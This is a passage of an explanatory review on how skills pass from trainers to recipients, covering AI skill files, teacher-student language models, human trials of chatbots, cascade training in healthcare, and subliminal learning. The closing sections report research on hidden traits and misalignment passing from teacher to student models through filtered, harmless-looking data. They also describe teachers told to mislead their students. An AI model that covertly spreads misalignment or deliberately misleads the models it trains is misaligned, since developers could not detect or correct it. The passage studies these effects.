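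Lan and colleagues then adapted the files. They ran both agents on 20 training tasks, had language models list where the weak agent's procedure fell short, and rewrote the file to make those steps explicit. They repeated this up to six times and kept the version that scored best on 30 further tasks. For GPT-4.1 mini, this nearly doubled the score it had reached with the original file. For GPT-5.4 mini, most of the gain came from undoing the damage done by the original file, since its new score of 51.5% is only seven more tasks out of 200 than it completed with no file.

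EvoSkill, a rival method, improves a file by studying the weak agent's failures, without looking at a strong agent. It brought GPT-4.1 mini to 36.5% and GPT-5.4 mini to 50.0%. Seeing how the strong agent worked therefore seems to have mattered a good deal for GPT-4.1 mini, the weaker model, and very little for GPT-5.4 mini.

GPT-5.4 also did better with the files adapted to the smaller models, scoring 76.5% with one and 81.3% with the other. This suggests that it had sometimes been skipping some of the same steps. The rewriting may also have fitted the files to this benchmark, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the adapted file raised GPT-4.1 mini from 44.4% to 69.2% on a different set of questions about tables. For developers, testing a file on a weak agent may be a cheap way to find gaps that tests on a strong agent would usually miss.

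### Do stronger agents write better files?

The spreadsheet file came from Anthropic, so those results are about the recipients. To learn about writers, researchers have to give files written by several models to several recipients.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, did this with six models. Their system has a model attempt some training tasks, then looks for differences between its successes and failures, especially on similar tasks. From these it writes a skill file, tests it on further tasks and revises it. The measure of success allows for the fact that a file can break things as well as fix them:

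net effect = (repairs − regressions) / number of tasks

A repair is a task that the agent fails without the file and completes with it, and a regression is the reverse. The system keeps the version with the largest net effect on the writer's own performance, unless the gain is too small.

In 120 comparisons across four benchmarks, a model used a finished file written by a different model. The recipient did more than five points better than with no file in 42% of the comparisons, and at least as well in 70%. In the remaining 30%, the file made the recipient worse, even though it had passed the system's test or was at least the writer's best attempt.

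The 70% is somewhat inflated because, when the system had rejected a writer's file, Ma and colleagues counted it in the comparison as a blank, which changes nothing and so does no harm. Each comparison also used only 100 tasks. A file with 15 repairs and 10 regressions has a net gain of five points, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about two times in five. Many of the smaller gains and losses could therefore be due to chance.

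The strongest agents did not write the most useful files. On simulated household tasks, the best writer on average was Qwen-2.5-7B, which completed 69% of such tasks without a file in the main experiment, compared with 93% for GPT-5.4-Mini. On simulated science experiments, the best writer was GPT-5.4-Nano, which ranked sixth of eight models by its own score. The method may favour weaker agents because it works by contrasting failures with successes, and an agent that completes 93% of its tasks leaves few failures to contrast. These rankings also depend on one file per model, so a second attempt might have come out differently.

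The system in *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) also learns from a model's attempts at training tasks, but it keeps a running record of recurring mistakes, remedies and rejected ideas, and consults it before each revision. The researchers repeated the writing process three times for each writer and averaged the results. They placed the files directly in the recipient's context, so the recipient didn't have to find them.

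Three models wrote files, and five models, including the three writers, used them. We averaged the published results over all five recipients to compare each writer's skill at the task with the usefulness of its files. In each of the last three columns, the number before the arrow is the writer's own score with no file, and the number after it is the recipients' average score with that writer's file.

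| Tasks | Recipients with no file | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.6-27B | Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 31.6 | 29.1 → 62.8 | 33.9 → 65.7 | 33.0 → 63.0 |
| Web search | 29.3 | 32.5 → 40.0 | 27.5 → 40.4 | 29.4 → 42.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 35.7 | 14.6 → 28.4 | 40.8 → 60.1 | 50.5 → 58.6 |
| Long documents | 40.0 | 30.2 → 42.5 | 42.1 → 42.2 | 48.6 → 45.9 |
| Household tasks | 49.6 | 24.4 → 69.8 | 52.8 → 71.7 | – |

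(Gemini got every household validation task right before the writing began, so it never wrote a file for them.)

The most striking result is from mathematics, where the file written by the small Qwen model raised the score of Gemma-4-31B, a model nearly eight times its size, from 33.9 to 73.1. Gemma's own file raised its score only to 56.7. Without files, the small model scored 29.1 on these problems, less than five points below Gemma, so despite the difference in size, this is not a clear case of a weak model teaching a strong one.

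The household tasks are better evidence that a weak performer can write good instructions. The small Qwen model succeeded at them less than half as often as the large one, but recipients did almost as well with the small model's file as with the large model's.

Spreadsheets are the exception. The small model could do very little with them, and recipients of its file scored an average of seven points lower than they did without it. Gemini's score fell from 50.5 to 18.1. Tang and colleagues found that the file was full of workarounds that helped the small model avoid errors, such as using single-line Python commands. These workarounds kept Gemini from writing the complete scripts it would otherwise have used. The file also called for so many separate checks that Gemini could run out of turns before finishing. The system had kept these rules because they raised the small model's validation score,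 and it had no other recipient to test them on.

On the long documents, the small model's file lowered that model's own score from 30.2 to 28.5 but raised the large Qwen model's from 42.1 to 52.9. According to Tang and colleagues, small models lose track of a multi-step search in a long text and go back to their usual way of reading. So a model can write a useful procedure that it can't follow itself. Testing the file only on the model that wrote it would have made it look harmful and missed the large model's gain.

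*Work2Skill* (2026) found that a larger model wrote better skill files than a smaller one, as most people would expect. GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote files for 64 office and everyday computer tasks, and each model then carried out the tasks with both sets. GPT-5.5 scored 9.46 points higher out of 100 with its own files than with Qwen's, and Qwen scored 2.55 points higher with GPT-5.5's files than with its own.

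The smaller lead is weak evidence, since Qwen fully completed nine tasks with GPT-5.5's files and eight with its own. GPT-5.5 fully completed 31 with its own files and 25 with Qwen's. Both comparisons also involve only one strong writer and one weak one, so they can't show whether a modest difference in ability would matter.

The writers in *SKILLGEN* and *WikiSkill* learned from a model's own attempts, while the writers in *Work2Skill* studied recordings of people doing the tasks correctly. Neither *Work2Skill* writer had to discover a working procedure or work around its own failures. They only had to understand the recordings and turn them into general instructions, which a stronger model may do better.

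The quality of the recording mattered about as much as the choice of writer. When the researchers removed the indexed screenshots, the descriptions of the on-screen controls or the keyboard logs, scores for GPT-5.5's files fell by 5.0 to 10.6 points. Scores fell by 9.5 points when a far smaller model replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer.

In a restaurant booking task from the same study, GPT-5.5's score depended on which instructions it followed. The user wanted a table for ten at one restaurant, three alternatives checked, and two restaurants saved as favourites. Three methods each produced a set of instructions from the same recording. With two of the sets, GPT-5.5 made the main booking but left the alternatives and favourites incomplete, scoring 55 out of 100. With the third, it scored 100. That set put the final confirmation after all the other steps and included rechecking fields that might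 reset when the agent moved between pages. The person in the recording may have done all this without thinking, but only the third method turned it into explicit steps.

### Explanations and lessons

Before skill files became common, researchers tested whether one language model could explain things to another. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) paired models of different sizes on questions about arithmetic, common sense and general knowledge. Normally the student model reasoned through a question and then answered it. When the teacher intervened, the student answered using the teacher's reasoning instead of producing its own.

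This design could easily end up testing whether the student can copy. In arithmetic, where the reasoning leads straight to the result, the researchers therefore showed the student only the first step. For the other two kinds of question, they checked by hand, on up to 100 examples, that the explanations did not give the answer away. They also limited how many questions the teacher could help with, from none to all.

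Larger teachers improved smaller students, and more help generally meant higher scores. Explanations written by people worked even better. Smaller models were of little use to larger ones when they explained randomly chosen questions, but they could help if they chose the questions well.

To choose which questions to explain, the teacher predicts the student's chance of answering each one correctly with and without an explanation. It ranks the questions by the difference and starts at the top, so a question where help would raise the student's chance from 20% to 70% comes before one where it would rise from 90% to 92%. The teacher needs only a few examples of how the student responds to help, but from these it learns something about the student that no test of the teacher's own ability would reveal. A less able teacher can do less harm with this method because it leaves alone the questions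 that the student would have answered correctly.

Helping a student model with a question is different from teaching it, because a student that does well only while the teacher supplies the reasoning may know no more than before. Saha and colleagues tested whether the help carried over by adding the teacher's explanations of some questions to the student's context and then asking it different ones. The explanations still improved its answers. Developers should measure how well a student answers with the teacher's help if the two will always work together, and how well it answers new questions without that help if it will later work alone.

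The researchers also told teachers to mislead their students, and the students that adopted the false explanations did no better than guessing. A capable model can therefore harm the models it teaches as effectively as it can help them, and its own test score would be the same either way.

*TeachBench* is a test of the second kind, since its teacher never sees the test questions. Its baseline is a student given only a list of topics. Saha and colleagues gave every student solved examples, so their baseline was a student with those examples but no help from a teacher.

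### Whether the instructor or the executor failed

Many agent systems divide a job between a main agent that plans or instructs and another that carries out the work. If the system completes 37% of its tasks, we can't tell from the score which agent to replace. The main agent may have given excellent instructions that the other couldn't follow, or it may have given bad ones that a capable agent followed faithfully.

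One way to find out is to change the instructor while keeping the executor, then change the executor while keeping the instructor. The experiment in *Work2Skill* has all the necessary combinations. These are the average scores on its 64 tasks, with partial credit:

| Source of the instructions | GPT-5.5 as executor | Qwen3.5-9B as executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.8 | 34.1 |
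| GPT-5.5 | 85.3 | 36.7 |

In the system in the bottom right corner, GPT-5.5 instructs Qwen and the score is 36.7. When GPT-5.5 executes the same instructions, the score is 85.3. When Qwen follows its own files instead, the score is 34.1, almost the same as with GPT-5.5's instructions, so the low score is clearly due to the executor rather than to poor instructions from GPT-5.5.

When Qwen instructs GPT-5.5, the system scores 75.8, but GPT-5.5 scores 74.7 without instructions. Qwen therefore adds about one point, while better instructions would have added more than ten. We can see this only by comparing against the row without instructions, because a strong executor can score well even when its instructor is useless.

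In this table, the instructor's effect depends on the executor. Replacing Qwen's instructions with GPT-5.5's raises one executor's score by 9.5 points and the other's by 2.6. The difference between these effects, about seven points, is called an interaction. It means that good instructions help more when the agent can use them. An interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the chance errors of four scores instead of two. Measured in fully completed tasks, this interaction is five out of 64.

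The spreadsheet results from Tang and colleagues show that comparing recipients on a single writer's file can mislead. With the small Qwen model's file, Gemini scored 18.1 and the large Qwen model 40.6. A tester with only this file would rank Gemini far below the large Qwen model as an executor. Without any file, Gemini leads by 50.5 to 40.8, and with its own file it reaches 76.6. Gemini's low score came from a mismatch between that writer and that recipient, and replacing either one would have raised it.

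A full grid of ten instructors and ten executors has a hundred combinations, but someone repairing one particular system usually needs far fewer. They can run the system as it is, with a better instructor, and with a better executor, and then run each executor without instructions. All of these runs should use the same tasks, so that the score changes only on tasks where the swap made a difference and the tester can count repairs and regressions, as Ma and colleagues do.

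If the instructions are a plan, there should also be a run in which the executor writes its own. Suppose an executor completes 50% of its tasks with no plan, 58% with its own plan and 60% with one from a stronger model. Of the ten-point gain over no plan, eight points come from having a plan at all, which the executor could have written itself, and only two come from the stronger model's help. *SkillsBench* includes a self-written condition for the same purpose, and its result shows that an agent can also do worse with its own instructions than with none.

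Skill files stay the same from one run to the next, so every executor can receive an identical copy. A main agent that gives instructions live changes them in response to what its executor reports, so the tester must also choose how to deliver them. Recording one plan and giving it to several executors keeps the comparison fair, but the main agent can't correct mistakes. If the main agent instead works with each executor directly, a weak executor also changes the instructions it gets. If a main agent does well live but its recorded plans fail, its strength lies in supervision, and the executor depends on that supervision.

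## Trials and field studies with human recipients

People are harder to test as recipients than agents are. A person decides what to tell the model, may read only part of the reply and can ignore it. People also remember tasks, so researchers can't fairly compare how one person does the same task with and without the model. They need a second, comparable group who work without it, and the simplest way to get one is to assign people to the two groups at random. Two trials published in February 2026 did this, one with medical advice and the other with laboratory work.

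### Medical advice from chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The possible actions ranged from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or, in the control group, any source they liked. Most of the control group used a search engine.

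The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table combines the researchers' averages with the figures for each model from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
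| Average of the three | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using one of the three | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming the condition. The Decoder, reporting on an early version of the paper, says 47% of the control group named the condition correctly. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives a figure of over 40% for people who used search tools, and Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford laboratory ran the trial, calls the difference statistically meaningful. Transfer was therefore negative for naming conditions and roughly zero for choosing an action, even though the models had done well at naming the conditions in the same scenarios.

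The models were much worse at choosing an action than at naming conditions, so they had less skill to pass on to people. Llama 3 was the worst of the three at choosing an action, even though it was the best at naming conditions. Someone who checked only its diagnoses would have missed this, and the action usually matters more to a patient. For example, a person who mistakes gallstones for something else but still sees a doctor will probably be all right.

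### Where the information was lost

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* identifies three points where information was lost. People often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small changes in wording could change its answer, and people struggled to separate the good advice in a reply from the bad.

CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* describes a conversation in which a participant reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour but left out details such as where they were and how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The article also quotes Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine, on the experience needed to work out which details matter. Doctors spend much of their training on this, and most of the participants had no medical training.

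In the best-known example of the second problem, two people with the same scenario, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Only the first message said that the pain had come on suddenly, but a doctor who heard the second account would probably have asked how the headache began.

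Participants did not always include a correct diagnosis in their final answer, even when it had come up in the conversation. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, and participants settled on an average of 1.33, only about a third of which were correct. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that the correct condition often came up during the conversation, but by the end the person no longer considered it a real possibility.

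Moderate losses at each of these steps can produce a poor result. If a correct diagnosis had a 70% chance of surviving each of three steps, it would survive all three only 34% of the time. The real losses at each step are uncertain. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the researchers studied only about 30 conversations in detail. CNA reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to come from the user. If that estimate is based on those 30 conversations, its 95% confidence interval is about 31% to 69%.

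Andrew Bean, the trial's lead researcher, questions whether a user should be responsible for knowing which symptoms to mention, since a chatbot could ask. Asking questions is part of giving medical advice, but a model doesn't need to ask any when a test supplies the whole scenario at the start. OpenAI told reporters that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the model used in the trial, which the company has since withdrawn. The figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't show whether people now make better decisions.

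The trial used models from late 2024, none of them reasoning models. Participants worked from a script instead of describing their own symptoms, and the chatbots ran without the background instructions a commercial product normally has. So the percentages may well differ for newer products. But greater medical knowledge alone would not have changed the first column of the table much, because the models could already name a relevant condition about 95% of the time.

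### Patients played by a model

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than the human participants. They conclude that neither simulated patients nor standard medical benchmarks predict the failures they found with people. Salisbury, in *AI medical chatbots* (2026), compares such tests to trying a drug in a test tube, since a drug that works well there may still fail in the body.

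A simulated patient probably makes the job too easy. The model playing the patient has the scenario in its context, so it can repeat the relevant details clearly, read every word of the reply and remember a diagnosis from earlier in the conversation. Real participants had trouble with all three.

This is a problem for any evaluation that uses models in place of the people a trainer is meant to help. It doesn't arise when the recipients really are models, so the simulated students in *TeachBench* can show how well a teacher teaches them, but not how well it would teach a teenager. A simulation that overrated every chatbot by the same amount could still rank them correctly, but the trial had only three chatbots, so a random ranking would match the correct one one time in six. Even a correct ranking would not have revealed that people did better on average with a search engine than with the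 chatbots. That result came from comparing real chatbot users with a control group of real people.

### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory trial gave people much longer to learn how to use the models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity.

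All participants began with four hours of training in using language models. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) did. One more success in the first group would have made the two rates almost equal.

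The trial had so few successes that it provides very little evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the models made no difference.

The researchers therefore added a post hoc analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to the AI models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have made success about a quarter less likely or more than two and a half times as likely.

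One of the five tasks showed some sign of a gain. With the models, 68.8% of people succeeded at it, compared with 55.3% without them (p = 0.059, one-sided). Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The second comparison is less reliable despite its lower p-value, because people may have dropped out of the two groups for different reasons. One low p-value among several tasks is also not very surprising.

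The participants' opinions could not replace these measurements. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Models have improved since mid-2025, people are getting more practice with them, and specialised tools may help more than a general chatbot. These are reasons to repeat the trial, preferably with tasks that more people can finish.

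### Human cascade training

The two trials had control groups but only one step from trainer to recipient, whereas cascade training programmes have at least two steps. Gask and colleagues describe three ways these programmes can fail, using names from an educational blog. A "sponge" is a trainer who absorbs the material but doesn't pass it on. In a "trickle down", trainers can't bring their learners up to the required standard, and in a "flood", the learners get more than they can take in. Testing only the trainer's knowledge would not reveal these failures.

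Gask and colleagues evaluated a Scottish suicide prevention programme in which 97 trainers taught 1,155 people in 148 sessions, 18 of which covered only two of the course's four modules. Their evidence comes from interviews with 60 trainers, learners and managers, which help to explain how organisations took up the training but don't measure what anyone learned.

Three other programmes tested people at more than one level. Woldesenbet, Kalou and colleagues (2019), in *An overview of the quality assurance programme for HIV rapid testing*, describe efforts to make HIV testing more reliable in over 2,000 South African clinics. *A multi-phase structured cascade model for mass training of community healthcare workers* covers the much smaller breast examination programme in the mountains of northern Pakistan. Oladeji, Ayinde and colleagues (2023), in *Cascade training for scaling up care for perinatal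 depression in primary care*, report on training Nigerian health workers to recognise and treat depression during pregnancy and the year after birth.

| What the organisers tested | South Africa | Pakistan | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainers' own competence | Questionnaire after the course (94 people) | Observed examinations, before and after the course (6) | No scores reported |
| Trainers' teaching | Observation of district courses (96) | No scores reported | Observation of six of the eight workshops (11) |
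| Trainees' competence | Questionnaires before and after, results unavailable | Observed examinations, before and after the course (15) | Knowledge test, before and after the course (198) |
| Lasting effects | Inspections of 1,915 clinics, and of 517 again about a year later | Observed examinations after more than a year (13 of the 21 trainers and trainees) | Knowledge test after six months (80) |

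In South Africa, 82 of the 94 people on the national course scored above 80% on the end-of-course questionnaire. But when assessors watched trainers at work in the districts, they judged only 58 of 96 ready to train others. The second group was larger, so it must have included people who weren't in the first. Even so, the results suggest that many trainers knew the material better than they could teach it. District teams were supposed to give the 38 trainers who weren't judged ready more training before they taught again, but nobody checked whether their teaching improved.

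The trainees' results are unavailable, so the next evidence is the clinics' scores on an inspection checklist. The median score rose from 64.1% to 76.6% across the 517 clinics that inspectors visited twice. Most of this improvement came from two parts of the checklist, which gave points for training staff and for taking part in an outside check of the clinic's accuracy. The score for the HIV test itself rose from 72.2% to 77.8%, but the scores for procedures before and after the test did not change.

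The outside check measured competence more directly. Each clinic had to test six samples blind and report which were positive. In every round, at least 95% of the clinics that replied passed, but between 13% and 36% of clinics never returned their results, and some of these may have had the most trouble with the test.

The programme also missed a chance to measure how much the extra level of training weakened the message. The national institute had trained about a third of the clinics directly, before the cascade began. Comparing their scores with those of the other clinics could have given a rough estimate, though the two groups also trained at different times. Woldesenbet and colleagues report the two groups' scores together.

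The Pakistani programme comes closest to a full cascade evaluation, because surgeons watched both trainers and trainees carry out breast examinations. The six trainers' median score rose from 62.4% to 89.3%, and that of their 15 trainees rose from 45.5% to 100%. The researchers write that the trainees improved at least as much as the trainers in all areas, but on a test of knowledge about breast cancer, the trainers went from 65.4% to 92.3% and the trainees only from 61.5% to 69.2%.

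So the practical skill seems to have reached the trainees largely intact, while much of the background knowledge did not. One possible reason is that the trainees watched a surgeon demonstrate the examination on video, so they learned part of the skill from an expert and the trainers added supervised practice. A group that saw the video but had no trainer would have shown how much the trainers contributed.

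The retest took place 14 months after the trainees' course and 17 months after the trainers' course, before anyone had a refresher. The median score was again 100%, which is encouraging but shows only that at least half of the 13 people got full marks. The organisers retested whoever was available, and people who still carried out examinations may have been easier to find than those who had stopped.

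The Nigerian organisers looked most closely at the teaching. Two psychiatrists trained 40 senior health workers and invited the 12 they considered most competent to teach, of whom 11 did. At least one psychiatrist sat in on every workshop to observe and help. In the workshops they rated, the trainers covered 82% of the items satisfactorily overall but only 57% in the module on what depression is and how to diagnose it. Trainers who weren't doctors had the most difficulty there, which a single overall score for each trainer would not have shown, so Oladeji and colleagues suggest pairing them with a doctor in future.

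The 80 trainees who took the knowledge test all three times averaged 12.3 out of 27 before the course, 15.4 straight after it and 14.7 six months later. They kept about three quarters of a modest gain, and even straight after the course they got more than 11 questions wrong on average. Yet of the 176 trainees who rated the course, 137 called it excellent and none called it fair or poor. Six months later, all 80 said they felt confident in assessing depression.

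These results were also obtained under favourable conditions. The psychiatrists had picked the most promising trainers, and the trainers visited the clinics every month to provide support. A programme that used all 40 candidates and then gave the clinics no further support might do considerably worse.

### Gains without a control group

None of the three programmes had a control group, so other changes during the same period may have contributed to their results. People can also do better on a test because they have taken it before. This could explain part of the three-point gain in Nigeria, but it is much less likely to explain the result in Pakistan, where trainees' median score on a practical examination more than doubled after three days of training.

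The studies therefore provide good evidence that a cascade can work, at least when experts choose the trainers carefully and stay involved. They can't show how much is lost at each level compared with training by an expert. In Pakistan, for instance, the surgeons taught the trainers for five days, and the trainers then taught their own learners for three. The organisers also selected the trainers for their experience and interest in teaching. Any difference between the two levels could come from the teacher, the length of the course or the learners.

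A systematic review that Gask and colleagues cite covered many small studies but found them too different to combine. In 13 of the studies, training the trainers improved knowledge, clinical behaviour or patient outcomes. Three also found that staff turnover made it hard to keep a programme going.

In healthcare, the final recipients are the patients, and a trainee's test score is only indirect evidence about them. In an earlier cascade programme by the Nigerian team, the share of patients who received a mental health, neurological or substance abuse diagnosis rose by an average of 400% over the following year. The health workers had evidently changed how they practised, which a knowledge test can't measure. But the additional diagnoses were not necessarily correct, and checking them would require re-examining the patients.

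## Experiments on traits that students inherit unnoticed

Most studies of trainers measure how much of the intended skill the student learns. A student can also pick up traits nobody meant to teach it, even from training data that consists only of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

### How a love of owls passes through numbers

The basic experiment goes like this:

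1. Researchers give a language model a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a few random numbers and ask it to continue the sequence.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on the remaining sequences. This student never sees the system prompt.
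5. They ask the student many differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

A control student trains the same way on numbers from a teacher that had no such prompt. If the first student names owls more often than the control, the preference must have come through the numbers.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated the experiment with three open models and tested preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals. In one case, where both students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the student of a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

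Most effects were smaller, and some were reversed. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none with any trait. The researchers don't know why Ministral was so little affected.

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written-out reasoning, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight new fine-tuning tasks. Cloud and colleagues also found that students can inherit misalignment, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, when they train on harmless-looking data generated by a misaligned teacher.

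In the original experiments, the student inherited the trait only if it shared a base model with its teacher. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later found weak transfer between different base models. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of writing numbers, and its preference can pass to students with different base models. But people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in those answers even after filtering, so this transfer may be closer to ordinary learning.

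A teacher and student sharing a base model is not unusual in practice. In AgoraBench, Llama 8B taught the base model that Meta had built it from. A teacher from the same family but of a different size usually has different starting weights from the student's, so it would not strictly meet the condition.

### One direction in the model's activations

How can numbers carry a liking for cats? Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the answer in the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes. They averaged these activations over many prompts, with and without the instruction to love cats, and took the difference:

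v = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

This difference is a steering vector. Adding it to a model's activations pushes the model towards the trait without any prompt.

Blank and colleagues removed the trait prompt and added the vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, and students still picked up the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed the vector, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Training had also shifted the student's activations in a direction that closely matched the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired preference.

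Their explanation is that the vector, among other things, makes the teacher more likely to talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the numbers alone. A student with the same starting weights can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, which also gives it the liking for cats.

If the student is a different model from the teacher, its vector for cats affects numbers differently, so learning it wouldn't help the student predict the teacher's numbers. Blank and colleagues checked this by adding OLMo's own trait vectors to OLMo, which made it worse at predicting numbers from Qwen teachers with the same traits.

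The explanation also helps predict which traits will pass to the student. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a vector could steer the untrained Qwen model towards an animal, the more often the student named that animal after training (a correlation of 0.75). Four of the vectors couldn't steer the model at all, and the student did not pick up those four preferences. But the vector does not account for the whole effect in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues studied mainly traits that came from a prompt.

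A student may also learn the topic without the teacher's attitude to it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained some students on numbers from a teacher that loved cats and others on numbers from a teacher that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students named a cat in 42% of answers if their teacher loved cats and 39% if it hated them, compared with 8% for the original model. Both kinds of student also made an image generator draw more cats when they handled its text processing. By contrast, students named the colour crimson as a favourite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it, but in only 3% if their teacher hated it. A tester who knows a teacher's opinions therefore can't assume that the student will share them.

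### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments used LoRA, a method that saves memory by leaving the model's own weights alone and training small added matrices. For each weight matrix W₀, the result is

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and α is a constant that scales the change. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

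Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank and found that subliminal learning first grew stronger and then weaker as the rank increased. For Qwen, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

They also found that the transfer depended on the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers in which students of a wolf-loving teacher, trained at rank 32, mentioned wolves when asked about their favourite animal. The Qwen prompt is Qwen's default, and the ChatGPT prompt tells Qwen that it is ChatGPT. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

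| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student in the bottom row appears to have either a strong preference for wolves or none, depending on one sentence about its name in the prompt. Nief and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is fragile. It is also a concern for testers, because a test with the wrong prompt would miss the trait completely.

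Feng and colleagues dispute the rise and fall. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank, because low ranks need larger rates. The effect then fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%.

The researchers argue that LoRA matters because it is a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages training from changing the model in complicated ways. If so, other forms of regularisation should have the same effect, and they did. At rank 256, a student trained on 10,000 sequences barely acquired the preference, but a student trained with an added penalty for large weight changes acquired it strongly. More varied data also helped. With enough of it, the preference passed even under full fine-tuning, though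 this took orders of magnitude more data than at rank 2.

This is good evidence against the claim that the effect occurs only with LoRA, but we can't tell from it how strong the effect is in ordinary use. Feng and colleagues report each student's results at the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly while its answers still made sense, whereas a developer would choose the rate that gave the best maths or coding score.

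The researchers also disagree about the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Blank and colleagues saw no effect with the simplest rule, stochastic gradient descent, and couldn't reproduce reports that the effect appeared after careful tuning. Feng and colleagues produced the effect with that rule by adding data. Even if the effect were confined to LoRA, it would reach many students because LoRA is so widely used.

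### Misalignment without a word from the teacher

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so there is no text from the teacher to filter. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether misalignment still passes from teacher to student.

The researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a well-behaved model on bad answers of one kind, such as harmful medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. Each student started as a copy of the original well-behaved model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts. Besides on-policy distillation, they tested supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers and off-policy distillation, in which the student matches the teacher's full probabilities on those answers. For these two methods, a language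 model first removed any answers that looked misaligned.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the table shows the percentage of test answers that were coherent but misaligned. This was 6.7% for the original model and averaged 83.3% for the teachers.

| Method | After varied everyday prompts | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5 | 31.8 |

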